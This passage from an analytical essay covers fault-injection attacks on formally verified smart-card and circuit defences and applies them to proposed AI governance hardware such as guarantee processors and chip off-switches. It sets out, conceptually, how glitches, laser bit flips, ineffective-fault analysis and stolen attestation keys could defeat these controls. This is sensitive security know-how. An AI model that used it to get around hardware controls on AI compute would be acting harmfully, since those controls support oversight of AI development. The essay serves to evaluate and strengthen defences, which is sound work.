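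Rauzy and Guilley covered more faults by working with formulas instead of specific numbers. Their tool puts an unknown value or a zero at each place where a fault can occur, simplifies the resulting formula and checks whether the output would reveal a prime factor. The calculation is no harder for a 2,048-bit key. They found many successful attacks on the unprotected algorithm and on Shamir's version. The algorithm by Aumüller and colleagues withstood every single fault in the model. It also withstood two faults, but only under the weaker fault model its designers had assumed.

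These results concern faults that alter data. A related proof, *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant's Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack* (2014), explicitly assumes that an attacker cannot change the program's control flow. Such a proof therefore does not cover an attacker who corrupts one half of the signature and then makes the card skip the test that would detect it.

### When one defence creates openings for other faults

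A countermeasure proven to work against one fault model can still make a program more vulnerable to faults outside that model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on a start-up program that should run new firmware only if its hash matches the expected value. They applied the instruction replacements of Moro and colleagues and confirmed that skipping any single instruction could not start unauthorized firmware. But the total number of exploitable faults across ARMORY's 24 fault models rose from 21 to 111 with one compiler setting and from 8 to 233 with another.

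Most of the new attacks flipped a bit in an instruction. The protected program contains more instructions, so it has more bits that, if flipped, could redirect it to the code that starts the firmware. Adding a control-flow check removed almost all of these attacks. In a second program, an AES encryption, every combination of the two defences increased the total number of exploitable faults, partly because neither defence was designed to detect wrong data.

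These totals count possible attacks but not how likely each one is. ARMORY cannot determine whether a laser or voltage glitch could flip the required bit on a particular chip. The protected program may still be safer if an attacker can cause skips easily but precise bit flips only rarely. The simulation does show that a developer cannot assume a defence is harmless outside the fault model it was designed for.

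Small changes to the compiled program can also make it easier to attack. With one compiler setting, moving two parts of the start-up program to different addresses added ten exploitable faults, although the source code stayed the same. In the new layout, flipping one bit made a jump land exactly where the new firmware starts. A proof about the source code cannot reveal this, because addresses are not assigned until the program is compiled and linked.

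In the tests with two faults, one attack made the hash comparison succeed without disturbing the comparison itself. The first fault skipped the hash calculation, which left zeros in the memory reserved for the result. The second made the program read the expected hash from another area that also contained zeros. The program then compared zeros with zeros, so repeating the comparison would not have stopped the attack.

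Random tests can easily miss attacks of this kind. *InjectV* (2026) describes a simulator for RISC-V, an open processor design. The simulator first analyses a program to find promising targets for fault injection. On a set of PIN checks with increasingly strong defences, this guided injection found 48 security violations, while random injection found two. Of the 48, 27 came from corrupted memory and 21 from corrupted registers, 16 of them from a single register. Guided injection does not prove that it has found every attack.

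### Proofs about circuits

Many defences exist only in hardware, where design software can remove them by accident. A synthesis tool converts a description of a circuit into logic gates and simplifies the logic to save space. It can remove a duplicate circuit as redundant, because both copies always agree when no fault occurs.

Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, therefore examined the finished list of gates. Their tool makes two copies of part of the circuit and changes one or more gates in one copy, for example by turning a gate's output from 0 to 1. It then converts both copies into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a case where the faulty copy gives a different output without raising an alarm. The designer chooses the inputs, the faults and the part of the circuit to examine, so the result covers only those choices.

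The researchers applied the tool to OpenTitan, a secure element with a public hardware design. In its AES circuit, which did not yet have these protections, a single fault in the counter for the encryption rounds could break the encryption. Faults in some control signals had the same effect. They designed countermeasures, checked them with the same tool and contributed them to OpenTitan.

Other parts of the chip already had defences, and the tool confirmed that the defences worked under the chosen fault models. One of these parts prevents a chip in normal use from entering a debugging state. It resembles the test-mode lock in the formal models of certified chips, but Nasahl and colleagues checked before manufacture whether a disturbed gate could break it without setting off an alarm.

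Analysing the circuit or the program alone can still miss attacks that depend on both. A flipped bit in a processor may be harmless during one instruction but enable an attack during the next. µArchiFI, a tool presented in 2023, models the processor and its program together to account for this. The joint model is very large because it has to represent the processor's internal state throughout the run. A later method, k-fault-resistant partitioning, reduces the work by first proving which parts of the processor can contain or detect up to k faults. The program analysis then has to consider only the remaining faults.

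The approaches differ greatly in what they cover:

| Work | Method | What it examined | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moro and colleagues | Model checking | Replacements for single instructions | One skip in each replacement |
| Christofi and colleagues | Proof with Frama-C | An abstract RSA program with reduced parameters | An intermediate value set to zero |
| Rauzy and Guilley | Symbolic algebra | Three RSA algorithms, the longest with 27 lines | One altered value, or two in a weaker model |
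| Boespflug and colleagues | Symbolic execution | A comparison of four-byte PINs | Up to eight inverted tests |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Exhaustive simulation | A start-up program that executes about 7,000 to 11,000 instructions without defences | 24 kinds of single fault, and pairs of those that do not target single bits |
| *InjectV* | Guided simulation | PIN checks with different defences | Corrupted memory and registers |
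| Nasahl and colleagues | Logical solver | Selected circuits of a secure element | One or more changed gates |

These examples are all much smaller than the Thales virtual machine, which has 8,000 lines of C. A developer could apply the same methods to the firewall's most important checks, but extending the full isolation proof to include faults would be a much larger task.

### When real faults exceed the model

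Even a complete proof that includes faults assumes that F and k cover everything the attacker can do. Experiments have contradicted this assumption for some plausible choices of F and k.

In *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks*, Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014) tested their verified instruction replacements with electromagnetic pulses on a 32-bit microcontroller. The defence did not seem to work at first. The processor fetched 32 bits from memory at a time, but many instructions were only 16 bits long, so the two copies of an instruction could arrive together. A single pulse apparently corrupted both, whereas the proof covered only one faulty instruction per replacement.

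The researchers then forced the program to use 32-bit versions of the instructions, so that each copy arrived separately. On a simple function call, this left very few errors in the register that mattered. The results were much less convincing for a function in FreeRTOS, a small operating system, where the defence worked well only against pulses of one polarity. Skipping one instruction in this function would let a program keep special privileges it should lose. The researchers concluded that the instruction-skip model was probably too simple for this code, since a pulse can also turn one instruction into another.

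They also tested a defence by Barenghi and colleagues that loads a value into two registers and raises an alarm if the copies differ. It can detect wrong data as well as skipped instructions. When they applied it with 32-bit instructions to all 14 instructions of another FreeRTOS routine, fewer than 20 faulty outputs remained at each voltage. It did not yet cover jumps and some other instruction types.

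The assumption that two neighbouring instructions are hard to skip has also become less plausible. In their paper on the verified replacements, Moro and colleagues did not consider two faults a few clock cycles apart a realistic threat. But the longer laser pulses in Dutertre's experiments skipped several instructions in a row, so they could defeat two adjacent copies of an instruction.

The same problem affects programs that monitor other programs. Kassem and Falcone proved that their monitors detect every inverted test and every forbidden jump in their model, and confirmed this with simulated attacks on a PIN check. The protected program sends each message to the monitor twice in a row, and the proof assumes that an attacker can suppress only one copy. The proof also assumes that the attacker can cause only one forbidden jump, because the monitor may miss a jump out of a block followed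 immediately by a jump back.

Simulators have a related limit, since they model only the published behaviour of a processor. ARMORY normally stops when a fault produces an invalid instruction, but a real chip may continue. Hoffmann and colleagues measured how two commercial chips handled a few of these instructions and added the results to the simulator. For one chip, this revealed six more attacks on a protected version of the start-up program. A simulation may therefore find no attacks only because it stopped too early.

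### Learning from faults that change nothing

Some attacks succeed even though every run satisfies the theorem. Suppose a card checks each RSA signature and raises an alarm if the signature is wrong. Suppose also that an attacker can change one chosen bit of the secret number d from 0 to 1 while the card loads it, but not from 1 to 0. This bias is realistic, since every changed bit in the 2013 load experiment by Moro and colleagues went from 0 to 1.

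Suppose a fault forces a secret bit to 1. If the bit is already 1, the fault changes nothing and the card releases a correct signature. If it is 0, the signature is wrong and the card raises an alarm. The card behaves as the theorem requires in both cases, but the attacker learns the bit. Yuce and colleagues include whether a fault had an effect among the results that an attacker can use to find a key.

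Hoffmann and colleagues mention a similar attack on encryption, statistical ineffective fault analysis, which Dobraunig and colleagues published in 2018. In a simplified version, a card encrypts each message twice with AES and releases the result only if both encryptions agree. During one encryption, the attacker forces a particular bit to 1 just before the last substitution step. The card then releases a result only if that bit was already 1.

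The attacker collects 20 released results and tries all 256 values for one byte of the final round key, working backwards each time to find the value the bit would have had. The right guess gives 1 all 20 times, while a wrong guess gives 1 about half the time and so has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20. The attacker repeats this for the other key bytes without ever seeing a wrong result. In practice, pulses that miss their target add noise, so the attacker needs more results.

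Comparing two computations does not prevent this attack, because the comparison reveals whether the fault had an effect. Limiting the number of alarms helps. In the RSA example, about half the attempts cause an alarm if the bits of d are evenly divided between 0 and 1. A card that erases its key at the tenth alarm would reveal about 20 of 2,048 bits on average. But an owner may not want the card to destroy its key after a few errors, and the attacker may be able to interrupt the counter.

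A proof could cover these attacks with a stronger policy, under which the secret must not affect whether an alarm occurs. The theorem with k faults concerns one run at a time, but this policy requires comparing runs with different secrets and the same fault, which makes the proof harder.

### An assumption that laboratories can test

Supporters of proofs that include faults can reply that every proof about a physical device needs some assumption about the device, and that the assumption should be one people can test. The assumption that a pulse skips at most one instruction is much more specific than Thales's condition that nothing disturbs execution. A laboratory can test it by firing pulses at an open sample while the sample runs a test program, then counting the missing instructions. A single pulse that skips two instructions would disprove the assumption.

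The developer then knows which theorem no longer applies and can try to prove another with a larger k or a broader F. Evaluators can also concentrate on the faults the proof excludes, which would use their limited time better than repeating attacks the proof already covers.

This reply is partly convincing, but tests can disprove a fault model more easily than confirm it. A laboratory cannot try every position, moment and type of disturbance, and a new technique may produce faults that nobody considered. The number of faults a proof should allow for, k, also depends on the attacker. The double-fault attacks on the ATECC608A and TROPIC01 suggest that k = 1 is too low for a chip that must withstand attacks by a well-equipped laboratory.

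## What this implies for AI governance hardware

AI governance hardware means chips or enclosures that would enforce rules about artificial intelligence (AI) or report on AI computation. Some researchers want such hardware to protect agreements about AI, much as a smart card usually protects one person's money or identity. Companies train large AI models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved, and the largest developers use more than 100,000 of them. Governments might want reliable evidence of how much computation went into a model, or want smuggled accelerators to stop working. The owner of an accelerator may want to break such rules, just as the owner of a prepaid travel card may want to raise its balance.

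### The main designs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor. Data and instructions enter and leave through this chip, so it can count operations, encrypt results and sign statements about the work. When several devices contribute to one model, their guarantee processors exchange signed receipts, add up the operations and confirm that the total is below an agreed limit without revealing the total. They could also block forbidden work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and can permanently disable the accelerator.

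Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the control over the accelerator itself. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the computing circuits. Each performs a simple but necessary task, such as routing data left or right, and works only while it has an allowance:

```
1  at power-up: allowance = 0
2  send a fresh random number to the licensing authority
3  if the reply is a valid licence for that number: add n to allowance
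4  before each operation: if allowance == 0, stop
5  allowance = allowance - 1, then perform the operation
```

The authority signs licences with a private key that it keeps elsewhere. The blocks contain only the matching public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

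The cheapest option is to adapt counters that accelerators already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 counts operations, memory accesses and power use, and that extra logic could compare these counts with a licensed maximum. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes licensing through firmware, which needs tamper-resistant memory to record the licences a chip has used. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest design against a hostile owner, because engineers built them for debugging and because firmware can access them.

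### What the designs say about proof and physical attack

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) relied most heavily on proof, arguing in *Provably Safe Systems* for building AI systems that provably meet requirements specified by people. David Dalrymple's original idea for the guarantee processor was similarly ambitious. He imagined tamper-proof devices with no software bugs that would enforce rules without reporting to anyone. Dalrymple and his co-authors, Petrie and colleagues, now think early versions cannot achieve this, because nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They expect that inspectors will have to examine some devices. Inspectors need to know where the devices are, which removes some of the privacy the original idea promised.

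The more recent proposals rely less on proof. Petrie's off-switch depends on the number of blocks. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that the security logic on small processors inside Nvidia's accelerators "appears to be formally verified", but warn that complex components are hard to formally verify. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest verifying how the most critical software behaves under attack, which would require proofs that account for faults. They doubt this is possible for every component.

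Petrie expects attackers to use voltage and laser glitches against the licence check, and suggests randomising its timing and adding detectors that reset the allowance. Petrie and Aarne describe an attacker replacing an accelerator's firmware and glitching the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. Ledger Donjon attacked the same check on TROPIC01. Petrie and Aarne suggest running several guarantee processors in parallel and comparing their outputs. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could start from OpenTitan, the open secure element whose circuits Nasahl and colleagues tested for faults.

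### Prototypes, products and law in late 2026

None of the designs is ready for use against a hostile owner. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power consumption from outside, but Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, then four more years to deploy them widely enough. If they had started in late 2026, they would have finished between 2032 and 2034.

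Some of the parts already exist as products:

| Part | Status | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and a unique key in each chip | Built into the H100 | Does not protect the accelerator's operation from physical attack |
| Licences that unlock features of a processor | Sold by Intel as "Intel On Demand" | A commercial product, not designed for treaty enforcement |
| Enclosures that react to tampering | Four products had the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140 in April 2025 | Would need adapting to an accelerator's size and heat |
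| Location checks based on reply times | Feasible soon in software, according to Ansari | Depend on keeping each chip's key secret |

In a location check, servers at known places send the accelerator a question and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the device holding the signing key is nearby. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who extracts the key can put it in another device at the approved place and keep the accelerator somewhere else.

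In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within about a year of becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads these as alternatives that the Commerce Department can choose from. If so, audits could satisfy the law without any change to the chips. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating objects before a predictable audit.

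The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and even if it can build a tracking feature, it may not be able to protect it from the chip's owner. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass.

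### Attacks on server processors

Confidential computing is the existing technology closest to the reporting function of a guarantee processor. A server processor runs a program in an isolated area, often called an enclave, that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. In a step called attestation, the processor then signs a statement identifying the program running there.

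Ansari lists several attacks on SGX, Intel's version of this technology. Foreshadow and SGAxe were software side-channel attacks that extracted secrets, including keys used for attestation. Plundervolt was a fault attack in which software lowered the processor's voltage until calculations inside the enclave went wrong. The researchers recovered an RSA key from a faulty result, much as Boneh and colleagues had described.

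Other researchers have used physical access. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and colleagues (2021) used a voltage glitch to make the security processor built into AMD server processors run their own code. They could then extract keys and forge attestations. *TEE.fail* (2025) recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines without injecting a fault, by placing a device between the processor and its memory and observing the encrypted traffic. It also showed how to use such keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing for AI workloads.

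An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false statement that a remote verifier cannot distinguish from a true one. The attacker could forge a signed report about AI training in the same way. Ansari confirms that confidential computing generally leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, so the makers of these processors can say they never promised to resist them. This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer whose provider guards the building and wants to keep its reputation, but an AI agreement may have to work even when the company or state guarding the building is the attacker.

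### The argument from smart cards to accelerators

The case against relying on proof alone has four premises:

1. Engineers can prove the rule-checking code correct.
2. The proof assumes that the chip executes the code as written.
3. The owner has the chip, enough time and a motive to make it do something else.
4. Attackers have successfully injected faults into smaller chips that manufacturers have hardened against physical attack for much longer.

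A proof about the code cannot guarantee that an accelerator in its owner's possession complies with the rules or reports accurately. Whether the proof is useful alongside other protections is a separate question.

#### Proving the code correct

This is realistic for a simple licence check. For one of Petrie's security blocks, let *a* be the allowance, *u* the number of operations since power-up, *L* the number of licences accepted and *n* the operations each licence permits. The invariant is

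a + u = n × L.

At power-up, both sides are zero. A new licence adds n to both sides, and each operation takes one from a and adds one to u. Since a is never negative, u can never exceed n × L, so the block never performs more operations than its licences allow.

It is much harder to prove that hardware correctly enforces a rule about AI training. The guarantee processors have to combine records from thousands of accelerators and decide which operations contributed to which model. Updates would also change the rules, and each change could require new proofs. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may exploit a badly specified rule even if the code implements it perfectly. Some aims cannot be expressed as rules of this kind, because a chip cannot detect whether someone intends to repair a weakness in a computer system or exploit it.

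#### Assuming faithful execution

A single fault can break the invariant for the security block. If the allowance is a 40-bit number and a laser changes its highest bit from 0 to 1, the block gains 2³⁹ operations, about 550 billion, without a licence. A fault could also force the random number generator to repeat a number, which would let the owner reuse the old licence for that number.

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks. This resembles a proof that allows for k faults, with k in the thousands. If a glitch has an independent 50% chance of defeating each of 10,000 blocks, the chance that it defeats all of them at once is 0.5^10,000, which is effectively zero.

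But the attacker may not have to do it all at once. If a successful fault leaves a large allowance behind, the attacker can move from block to block and will need about 20,000 attempts on average, which takes five and a half hours at one attempt per second. The allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack after every restart. This would be a serious nuisance for the owner of 10,000 accelerators, but it would still be possible.

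The blocks may also fail together, because many have the same circuit and a voltage glitch can affect a large part of the chip. Random timing should make a synchronised attack harder, and Petrie recommends mixing several types of block so that they don't all share one weakness. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for glitch detectors and side-channel protection. However, the main design has no secret to leak through a side channel, and blocks twice as large would still take up only about 1% of the H100.

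#### Time and motive

The owner clearly has physical access to the chip. The time available for an attack is shorter than for a passport or a bank card, because accelerators become obsolete quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. Ledger Donjon needed about a month for its first success against TROPIC01, so several years could be enough even for a much harder target.

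The motive to attack governance hardware depends on its owner. A company in a country with strict enforcement has to limit how many people it involves, because its own employees might expose it. This risk doesn't always deter companies, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in cheating on emissions tests, as Petrie and Aarne note. Petrie designs the off-switch mainly to withstand attacks by a secret project with a $1 billion budget.

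#### Evidence from smaller chips

The laser attack on the Tangem card's certified chip shows that long experience with hardening does not protect every decision made by software on a chip. It does not show that a laser attack would work on an accelerator in a sealed enclosure, and no published success rate for such an attack is known. The Tangem result's relevance to accelerators depends on how similar they are to smart cards.

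The argument applies to every design whose guarantee depends on software or logic executing correctly. Proof remains valuable because a software bug is the weakness that takes the least effort to exploit at scale. An attacker who finds one may be able to use it on every accelerator without opening any of them.

### How accelerators differ from smart cards

O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers. Accelerators use hundreds of watts, run at billions of clock cycles per second and combine several silicon dies in one package. Existing attacks and protections both need testing under these conditions.

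Heat is the main problem for the enclosure. The Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and any opening for cooling air could also let in an attacker's tool. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that blocks a direct path, or circulating liquid inside the enclosure and transferring its heat at the wall. Heat also hinders the attacker, who has to cool the accelerator while exposing its silicon to a laser. But it may not hinder an attack on a start-up check, which could run before the accelerator does any heavy work.

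An accelerator module has room for defences that don't fit on a smart card. A fine conductive mesh around the module can detect drilling, and radio waves inside the enclosure can reveal a change in its shape. Several sensors can each trigger the tamper response, and a battery can keep them running when the owner disconnects the power. But a battery cannot run the accelerator itself, so the owner still controls a power supply that enters the enclosure. The designers would have to filter that supply well enough to stop a glitch from reaching the protected circuits.

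Repairs and false alarms are a bigger problem for AI accelerators than for smart cards. During 54 days of training on 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open enclosures for repairs, an attacker can disguise tampering as maintenance. If each enclosure raised a false alarm only once in 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 enclosures would still have 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. If each alarm permanently destroyed an accelerator, operators would press for less sensitive sensors.

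Small features and complex packages make it harder to find and alter a particular circuit. Petrie notes that common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the most advanced chips. Small transistors offer less protection against brief disturbances, since even a wide laser beam can cause a precise fault. Complexity also makes it harder for inspectors to find a weakness planted during manufacture.

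### Companies, criminals and states

Ansari distinguishes attackers by what they can do:

| Attacker | Likely methods | Defence that Ansari considers appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding licences or reports | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence logic | Signed firmware and other existing protections |
| A well-funded group without state backing | Voltage glitches and side-channel measurements on selected chips | Protection that makes cheating cost more than compliance |
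| A state | Circuit editing, full reverse engineering, sabotage during manufacture | Evidence of tampering that others can later detect |

O'Gara and colleagues focus on how much the attacker fears discovery. Some attackers will spend little and avoid any risk, some will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and some do not mind being caught. A state can move between these groups. It has to hide its attacks while it wants others to believe it is keeping a treaty, but after openly leaving the treaty it can put thousands of specialists to work on its accelerators.

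States can also interfere much earlier. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping to design an enclosure might make it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack that only that state knows about. This would give the state an advantage in attacking every device built to that design. A proof about the design's code would not reveal the weakness.

### Whether physical attacks scale

Ansari argues that physical attacks by states "do not scale" because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. The Tangem attack took about two hours per card once the team had found the right place and moment. If each accelerator took the same time, attacking 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. A team of 20 could finish in six months.

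This is only an illustration, since nobody has published such a rate for accelerators. The result depends heavily on the time per unit:

| Working time per accelerator | Work for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 person-years |
| 8 hours | 40 person-years |
| 40 hours | 200 person-years |
| 167 hours (10,000 edits of one minute each) | about 830 person-years |

If one person-year costs $250,000 including equipment, the last row comes to a little over $200 million. The secret project in Petrie's threat model has almost five times that much, so the cost of labour alone does not rule out the attack.

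The risk of destroying accelerators could be a stronger barrier. If each edit has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the chip, about 37% of chips survive 10,000 edits. If the chance is one in 1,000, only about one chip in 22,000 survives. Spreading the security blocks over the chip could make permanent editing impractical, but it gives less protection against faults that leave the silicon intact.

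Physical work has been done on a large scale before, as on the production line in Brightsight's list of voltage-glitch attacks. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those cards probably had little protection against being rebuilt, so the example shows that factories can handle the volume but not that they could defeat a sealed module. Ansari's claim is plausible for slow, delicate circuit editing, but too broad if applied to every physical attack.

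The number of accelerators an attacker must alter also depends on the attacker's aim. Stealing a valuable AI model may require altering only one. Faking the location of smuggled accelerators requires one key for each accelerator. Evading licences for a large training run may require thousands of successful attacks.

If all accelerators shared one signing key, one successful attack would let the attacker forge reports for all of them. A design that gives each accelerator its own key can still rely on a shared secret. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure whose physical properties produce a unique key, which decrypts the accelerator's firmware. Opening the enclosure destroys the key. But if every accelerator uses the same firmware, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, to run accelerators whose enclosures no longer produce the key.

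### Comparing the responses

| Response | What it achieves | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key in each accelerator | One stolen key is useful for only one device | Repeating a quick attack many times |
| Tamper response | Erases keys or disables the accelerator during the attack | A fault that does not trigger the sensors |
| Tamper evidence with inspection | Exposes the owner to discovery | An attack that leaves no trace, or an owner who accepts discovery |
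| Open design | Lets outsiders look for missing checks and hidden functions | A manufactured chip that differs from the published design |
| Paid attack trials | Measure how long an attack takes to find and repeat | Attacks that nobody tried |

Using separate keys is the easiest improvement to justify, because an attacker who extracts one key must still attack the others separately. For Petrie's off-switch, the most important key is the licensing authority's private key, because anyone who stole it could produce licences for every accelerator that accepts it. Petrie proposes to store this key in certified security modules, require several parties to approve its use, and give different batches of chips different keys.

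Erasing keys in response to tampering protects secrets and stops the accelerator from signing reports, but the owner may still be able to use it for secret work. Preventing that requires disabling the accelerator as well, for example by permanently changing thousands of tiny switches throughout the chip. The sensors must react before the attacker can cut them off. Petrie and Aarne note that active sensing can respond within milliseconds, while deriving a key from the enclosure's physical properties may take seconds.

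Rival states would probably insist on an open design, because each would otherwise suspect the other of hiding a back door. Inspectors could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published plans. But makers of secure enclosures often keep their defences secret, and published code can help an attacker, as it did with TROPIC01. Openness therefore suits the guarantee processor's logic better than an enclosure that depends on attackers not knowing where its sensors are.

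Trials could replace the assumed two hours with a measurement. A developer could pay several independent teams to attack complete modules, give some of them the design documents and offer an extra reward for repeating the attack on 20 new units. The results should include the time and failure rate for each repetition. For a fleet of accelerators, these figures matter more than the combined score that smart card evaluators use. Petrie and Aarne recommend outside attack tests for the enclosure. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods would take two to ten person-years, within a larger programme costing $10 million to $100 million.

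### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that AI governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating but have no power to switch off a reactor. Petrie and Aarne agree when the purpose of an agreement is verification. A state that wants to keep the benefits of a treaty has a reason not to leave traces of tampering.

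Random inspections are quite effective against tampering on a large scale. For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the table gives the approximate number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit:

| Altered accelerators | If inspectors recognise every altered unit | If they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

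An attacker who alters 10,000 accelerators faces a high risk of detection even if the seals are mediocre, but one who needs only 100 faces a much lower one. The owner could also report a few altered devices as lost, so inspectors have to account for every missing unit.

The calculation assumes that an attack leaves detectable evidence. Voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses usually leave no trace on the chip, so the evidence has to come from a broken seal, a damaged enclosure or an alarm record that the attacker cannot erase. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals could be defeated. Trials should therefore test whether an attack succeeds and whether inspectors can recognise a successful one.

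The opposing view is strongest where discovering an attack later changes nothing. If an attacker copies a secret AI model from one accelerator, evidence found a month later does not undo the theft. If a state has openly abandoned a treaty, it has no reason to fear an inspector. Smuggled accelerators are a particularly clear case, because inspectors cannot find them to examine them. Evidence of tampering is useless for these devices, and an off-switch in them has to resist the attack itself.

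Tamper-evident enclosures, combined with unannounced inspections, are a reasonable standard for a treaty that both sides still want to keep, provided that trials show the enclosures record the attacks that matter. If an owner no longer cares about being discovered, enforcement needs a tamper response or an off-switch that still works under repeated attack. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.
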